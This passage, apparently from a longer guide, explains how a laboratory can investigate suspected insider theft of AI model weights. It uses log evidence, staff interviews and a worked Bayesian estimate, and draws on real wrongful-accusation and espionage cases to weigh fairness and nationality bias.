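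An outside copy also makes the response more urgent, because someone could download it again within hours. The team should block the address, pause the account's access to the weights and ask the cloud provider to freeze the storage before it knows who is responsible. A pause of a day or two does little harm to an honest researcher if someone explains it afterwards. Asking the researcher early can also help, because if they used a personal account to avoid a long queue, they can delete the copy sooner than any provider will respond to a request.

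### Looking for the job that used the copy

The scheduler's log should show whether any job read the copy. In session A, the comparison job reads the whole 8-bit file at nine the next morning under the same experiment identifier, and writes out the accuracy of both versions. This makes legitimate work far more likely, but someone with a real project could run the job and also steal the copy, so the team still has to trace the files.

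The absence of a job rules out even less, because jobs wait in queues, crash before they read anything, or become unnecessary when a colleague gets the answer first. An investigator who looked on Tuesday night would have found no job in either session. The team should look for cancelled and failed jobs that name the file. Unless a copy is outside the laboratory, the team can also wait a few days to see whether a job runs.

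If the copy is still unread after that, its owner will get the automatic question about unread copies anyway. Sending that question early often settles the matter. It is also harmless, because the question contains no accusation and a thief would learn nothing about an investigation from it.

### Comparing with colleagues

Kantchelian and colleagues describe how an analyst investigates why someone opened a sensitive file. The analyst looks up the person's role, team and projects, and checks whether they have worked with the team that owns the file. For checkpoints, the analyst would also check whether anyone else converted the same model that week, used the same destination or was waiting for the results. McGough and colleagues add that a change of role can cause a false alarm, because a new manager may start opening personnel records. A resignation can also cause one, because people who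 are leaving run final comparisons for whoever takes over.

This comparison might have helped Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the U.S. National Weather Service. According to an Associated Press report by Cornwell, the government accused her of unlawfully downloading data from a restricted database of information about the nation's dams. The ACLU, which represented her, writes in *Sherry Chen v. United States* that she had used a password shared by the whole office to reach a database relevant to her job. If so, a check on how her colleagues logged in would have shown the same behavior across the office.

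If several colleagues sent checkpoints to the same unknown address, it probably belongs to an unregistered project, which makes theft by one person unlikely. The whole team could also be breaking a rule, in which case it would be unfair to punish only the person whose session was flagged. In session A, two teammates ran the same comparison on other checkpoints. In session B, nobody else has used the address and nobody was expecting results. Investigators should get as much of this as they can from logs, because asking colleagues about a named person can damage that person's reputation whatever the outcome.

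### Asking the researcher

The team doesn't need to interview the researcher in session A. In session B, it has saved the record and contained what it can, so it should talk to the researcher the same day, in person or by phone. An intruder who has hijacked the account could be reading the researcher's messages.

The order of the questions matters. When FBI agents arrested Aleynikov, he told them that he had taken only open-source files. Once their questions revealed that they knew his command history, he suggested that he had transferred "more files than he intended to". The change was informative because the agents had let him answer before showing what they knew. An investigator could likewise ask what the copy was for and where it is now before mentioning the cloud address.

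This approach can also trap honest people. A researcher who makes 20 copies a day will have made about 300 more by the time someone asks about an evening three weeks earlier, and may easily describe the wrong one. One of the charges against Chen was making false statements to investigators, so an interview can lead to a new accusation. The investigator should give the date and the checkpoint, let the researcher consult their notes, and treat a mistake about details as weak evidence.

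The researcher's answers can settle whether someone hijacked their account. If they confirm running the commands, an intruder is very unlikely. If they deny it, the team can check which machine opened the session and where the researcher was. It is harder to tell carelessness from theft. A careless researcher will usually open the account holding the copy on the spot, and the provider's records can show whether anyone else has downloaded the file. But a thief who realizes that the team has found the copy might do the same, so the team should verify that the copy has been deleted. Google instead accepted a signed statement from Ding.

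### Deciding and recording the reasons

The team can close the case, treat it as a policy breach, treat the researcher as the victim of an intruder, or refer it to lawyers and the police. Whatever it decides, it should record the explanations it considered, the evidence for and against each, any missing logs, and what new finding would reopen the case. If a conversion script caused the alert and sets off another one later, an analyst can then use the record to clear it in minutes. An outsider can also use the record to check the team's reasoning if the researcher is dismissed or the case leads to a lawsuit.

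Someone who doesn't depend on the accuser should make any serious decision about a flagged researcher. Feng Tao, a chemical engineering professor at the University of Kansas, was one of the first academics arrested under the Justice Department's "China Initiative" against economic espionage. A jury convicted him, but an appeals court acquitted him. High Plains Public Radio's *Kansas professor falsely accused of espionage wants university to pay for firing* (2026) reports that he is now suing the university. He claims that it built a case against him after an anonymous tip, and that the board that reviewed the charges was made up of untenured faculty, whose careers the university controls. The university had not responded to the lawsuit when the article was written. A laboratory would invite the same complaint if the head of security or the researcher's own manager chose the reviewers.

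### Putting numbers on the two sessions

The team can use Bayes' rule to combine its findings from the logs. The prior odds that a given researcher steals weights in a given week are about 1 to 50,000. All the percentages in the table are assumptions chosen only to illustrate the calculation.

| Signal | Share of thefts | Share of honest sessions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No job reads the copy | 60% | 3% | 20 |
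| A copy goes to an outside destination | 75% | 0.15% | 500 |
| Recent resignation | 25% | 5% | 5 |

Session B has all three signals. The combined ratio is 20 × 500 × 5 = 50,000, which brings the odds of theft to about even. Without the destination, the ratio is 20 × 5 = 100 and the odds are 1 to 500, or about a 0.2% chance of theft. The alert is not additional evidence, because the detector raised it on some of the same signals.

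The researcher in session A has also resigned, but the other evidence favors debugging. A job reads the copy in 40% of thefts and 97% of honest sessions, a ratio of 0.41. The copy stays inside in 25% of thefts and nearly all honest sessions, a ratio of 0.25. Multiplying these ratios by 5 gives about 0.5, so the odds of theft fall to roughly 1 to 100,000. This researcher is less likely to be stealing weights than a colleague picked at random, even though the commands were the same as in session B.

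Even odds in session B means a 50% chance of theft by anyone, including an intruder using the researcher's account. The other 50% is mostly careless breaches, plus a few legitimate transfers to storage that nobody registered. The team should get the copy back in every case, so it doesn't have to find out which one is true first.

### Correlated signals and missing logs

These three signals aren't fully independent. When an honest researcher sends a copy to an outside cluster for evaluation, the job that reads it also runs there, so the laboratory's scheduler has no record of it. Suppose 60% of honest copies sent outside have no visible job, the same share as in thefts. Then a missing job doesn't change the probability of theft once the team has accounted for the destination, and the chance of theft in session B is about 5%.

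The table shows how this and other changes affect session B.

| Change to session B | Combined ratio | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 50% |
| Honest copies sent outside also tend to have no visible job | 2,500 | 5% |
| Honest leavers abandon 30% of their copies, not 3% | 5,000 | 9% |
| The scheduler log is missing | 2,500 | 5% |
| The network log is missing | 100 | 0.2% |
| The network log is missing for this session only | 2,000 | 4% |
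| Theft is ten times rarer than assumed | 50,000 | 9% |
| Theft is ten times more common than assumed | 50,000 | 91% |

When a log is missing, the team should leave that signal out of the estimate rather than assume that nothing happened. With no network log, the chance of theft in session B is 0.2%. A log showing that the copy had stayed inside would lower the chance to 0.05%, and one showing the outside transfer would raise it to 50%. It is therefore worth some effort to recover the missing information, perhaps from the firewall or the bill for outgoing traffic.

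A gap in the log can also be evidence of theft, unless the log is missing for the whole cluster because a collector crashed. The 4% in the table comes from assuming that a gap confined to one session occurs in 10% of thefts and 0.5% of honest sessions, a ratio of 20.

Reporting a 50% chance of theft for session B would therefore be falsely precise. An investigator can defend a range of about 5% to 90%, and can say that most of the suspicion comes from the destination.

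### The harm of a wrong accusation

The chance of theft can help decide which actions are reasonable. If the laboratory dismissed everyone whose session had a 50% chance of being theft, half of those people would be innocent. At 5%, it would dismiss 19 innocent people for every thief. The laboratory can still pause access or block an address at 5%, because it can undo these steps the next day. Dismissals, police reports and public accusations are much harder to undo, so they need much stronger evidence.

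Chen's case lasted about ten years. An internal security unit at the Commerce Department, which runs the Weather Service, began investigating her in 2012. FBI agents arrested her in front of her colleagues in October 2014. Prosecutors dropped all charges days before her trial in March 2015, citing only "prosecutorial discretion". The department fired her anyway a year later. Government Executive's *Merit Board Judge Reinstates Commerce Scientist Accused of Spying* (2018) reports that an administrative judge ordered her reinstatement and that the department planned to appeal. The department put her on indefinite leave instead of letting her return to work. Her lawyers at Cooley (2022) announced a settlement in November 2022, which the ACLU values at about $1.8 million.

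Prosecutors dropped the charges against Xi after only four months, but Courthouse News' *Dusting Off Espionage Charges, Physicist Sues FBI Agent* lists the losses he claims in his lawsuit. Two days before the arrest, his dean had told him he would become permanent chair of the physics department. He lost that post, and other investigators took over his nine research projects, worth more than $1 million a year. The university barred him from campus and from talking to his students. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that an appeals court had revived the lawsuit more than seven years after the charges were dropped.

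These were criminal prosecutions, and much of the public account comes from the scientists' lawyers. A laboratory's internal inquiry would usually do less damage. But a researcher who loses access to the model may lose months of work, and one on a work visa may have to leave the country if dismissed. Wrong accusations also weaken security, because colleagues who see one will be less willing to report their own mistakes.

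Investigators can reduce the harm by telling few people about a case. No one outside the security team should learn the name of the researcher in Session A. If the researcher knows about the investigation and it clears them, the laboratory should confirm in writing that they were cleared and keep the matter out of their personnel file.

### Nationality and fairness checks

Nationality would add very little as a signal, though some security staff may want to include it because several known cases involve foreign start-ups and governments. Suppose that people of one nationality make up 20% of the researchers and, on a deliberately high guess, commit 40% of the thefts. The likelihood ratio is 2, which raises the odds of theft from 1:50,000 to 1:25,000. An outside destination has a likelihood ratio of 500 in the same calculation. Nationality is also the same in all of a person's sessions, so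 it can't help distinguish the session in which they stole a model from the hundreds in which they were debugging one.

The 40% would be hard to estimate without bias in any case, because investigators who look harder at one group will find more of its thefts, as with departing employees, and those finds will seem to justify the attention. The ACLU points out that prosecutors dropped three espionage-related cases against Chinese American scientists before trial within ten months, including Xi's and Chen's, and argues that the government targets people by ethnicity. Three cases can't establish how often that happens, but they show that this kind of suspicion can last for months without good evidence.

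A laboratory may have specific evidence about an individual that an investigator can check, such as an undisclosed payment from a foreign company.

Leaving nationality out of the detector doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because other features can stand in for it. Foreign contacts, late-night calls and travel are more common among people with family abroad. Facade, Google's detector, describes employees mainly by the people they work with, which could also reflect nationality if members of a group mostly work together. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore check that its final detections don't over-represent certain categories of employees. They don't name the categories or give the results in their ethics statement. They also exclude private meetings, personal accounts and general browsing from the data, and publish the method inside the company.

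A laboratory of 1,000 people would have trouble repeating that check. If the detector flagged everyone at the same rate, a group that makes up 20% of the staff would receive about 12 of the 59 false alerts a year. It would rarely receive 18 or more by chance, so the laboratory could treat 18 as a warning. If the detector flagged members of the group at twice the rate of everyone else, the warning would appear in about three years out of four, but at one and a half times the rate, it would appear in only about one year in three. Running the detector over several years of old logs would give more alerts to compare.

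A check for bias should cover the investigators as well as the software. A detector might flag two groups equally often while investigators interview one of them more. A laboratory will conduct too few interviews to detect this statistically, but it could give investigators copies of the same invented session under different names and see whether their decisions change.

### What a record can show about intent

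Aleynikov's case went through the courts for more than eight years, although he admitted the upload on the day of his arrest. A federal jury convicted him in December 2010, and an appeals court reversed the conviction in 2012 because the laws he was convicted under did not cover what he had taken. New York State then charged him under its own law. In 2015 a jury convicted him on one count, but the trial judge set the verdict aside. A state appeals court reinstated the conviction in 2017, and the state's highest court upheld it in 2018.

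The courts disagreed partly about what the law required to prove intent. The trial judge found no evidence that Aleynikov had sold the code or tried to, or that his new employer had hired him because of it. The higher courts decided that this didn't matter. The New York law required an intent to "appropriate" the use of the material, which could mean simply keeping control of it permanently, and Aleynikov conceded that he had never intended to return his copy.

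The evidence that Aleynikov had used the code came from outside Goldman's logs. The engineer who had designed one of the programs testified that software Aleynikov placed in his new employer's account shared roughly a dozen of the engineer's design decisions. As in Ding's case, Goldman's logs could show what he copied but not why. His attempt to hide the copying suggests that he knew the bank would object, but it doesn't show whether he wanted to build a competing system or, as he told the FBI, to look over the files later as someone might reread a college paper.

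McGough and colleagues conclude that software cannot detect a crime and can at best detect a breach of an organization's rules. If a laboratory forbids anyone to send complete weights to an unapproved address, the team investigating session B can establish a breach from the transfer log and the list of approvals, provided it has confirmed that the researcher ran the commands. The laboratory could then recover the copy and end the researcher's access without deciding whether they meant to sell the model.
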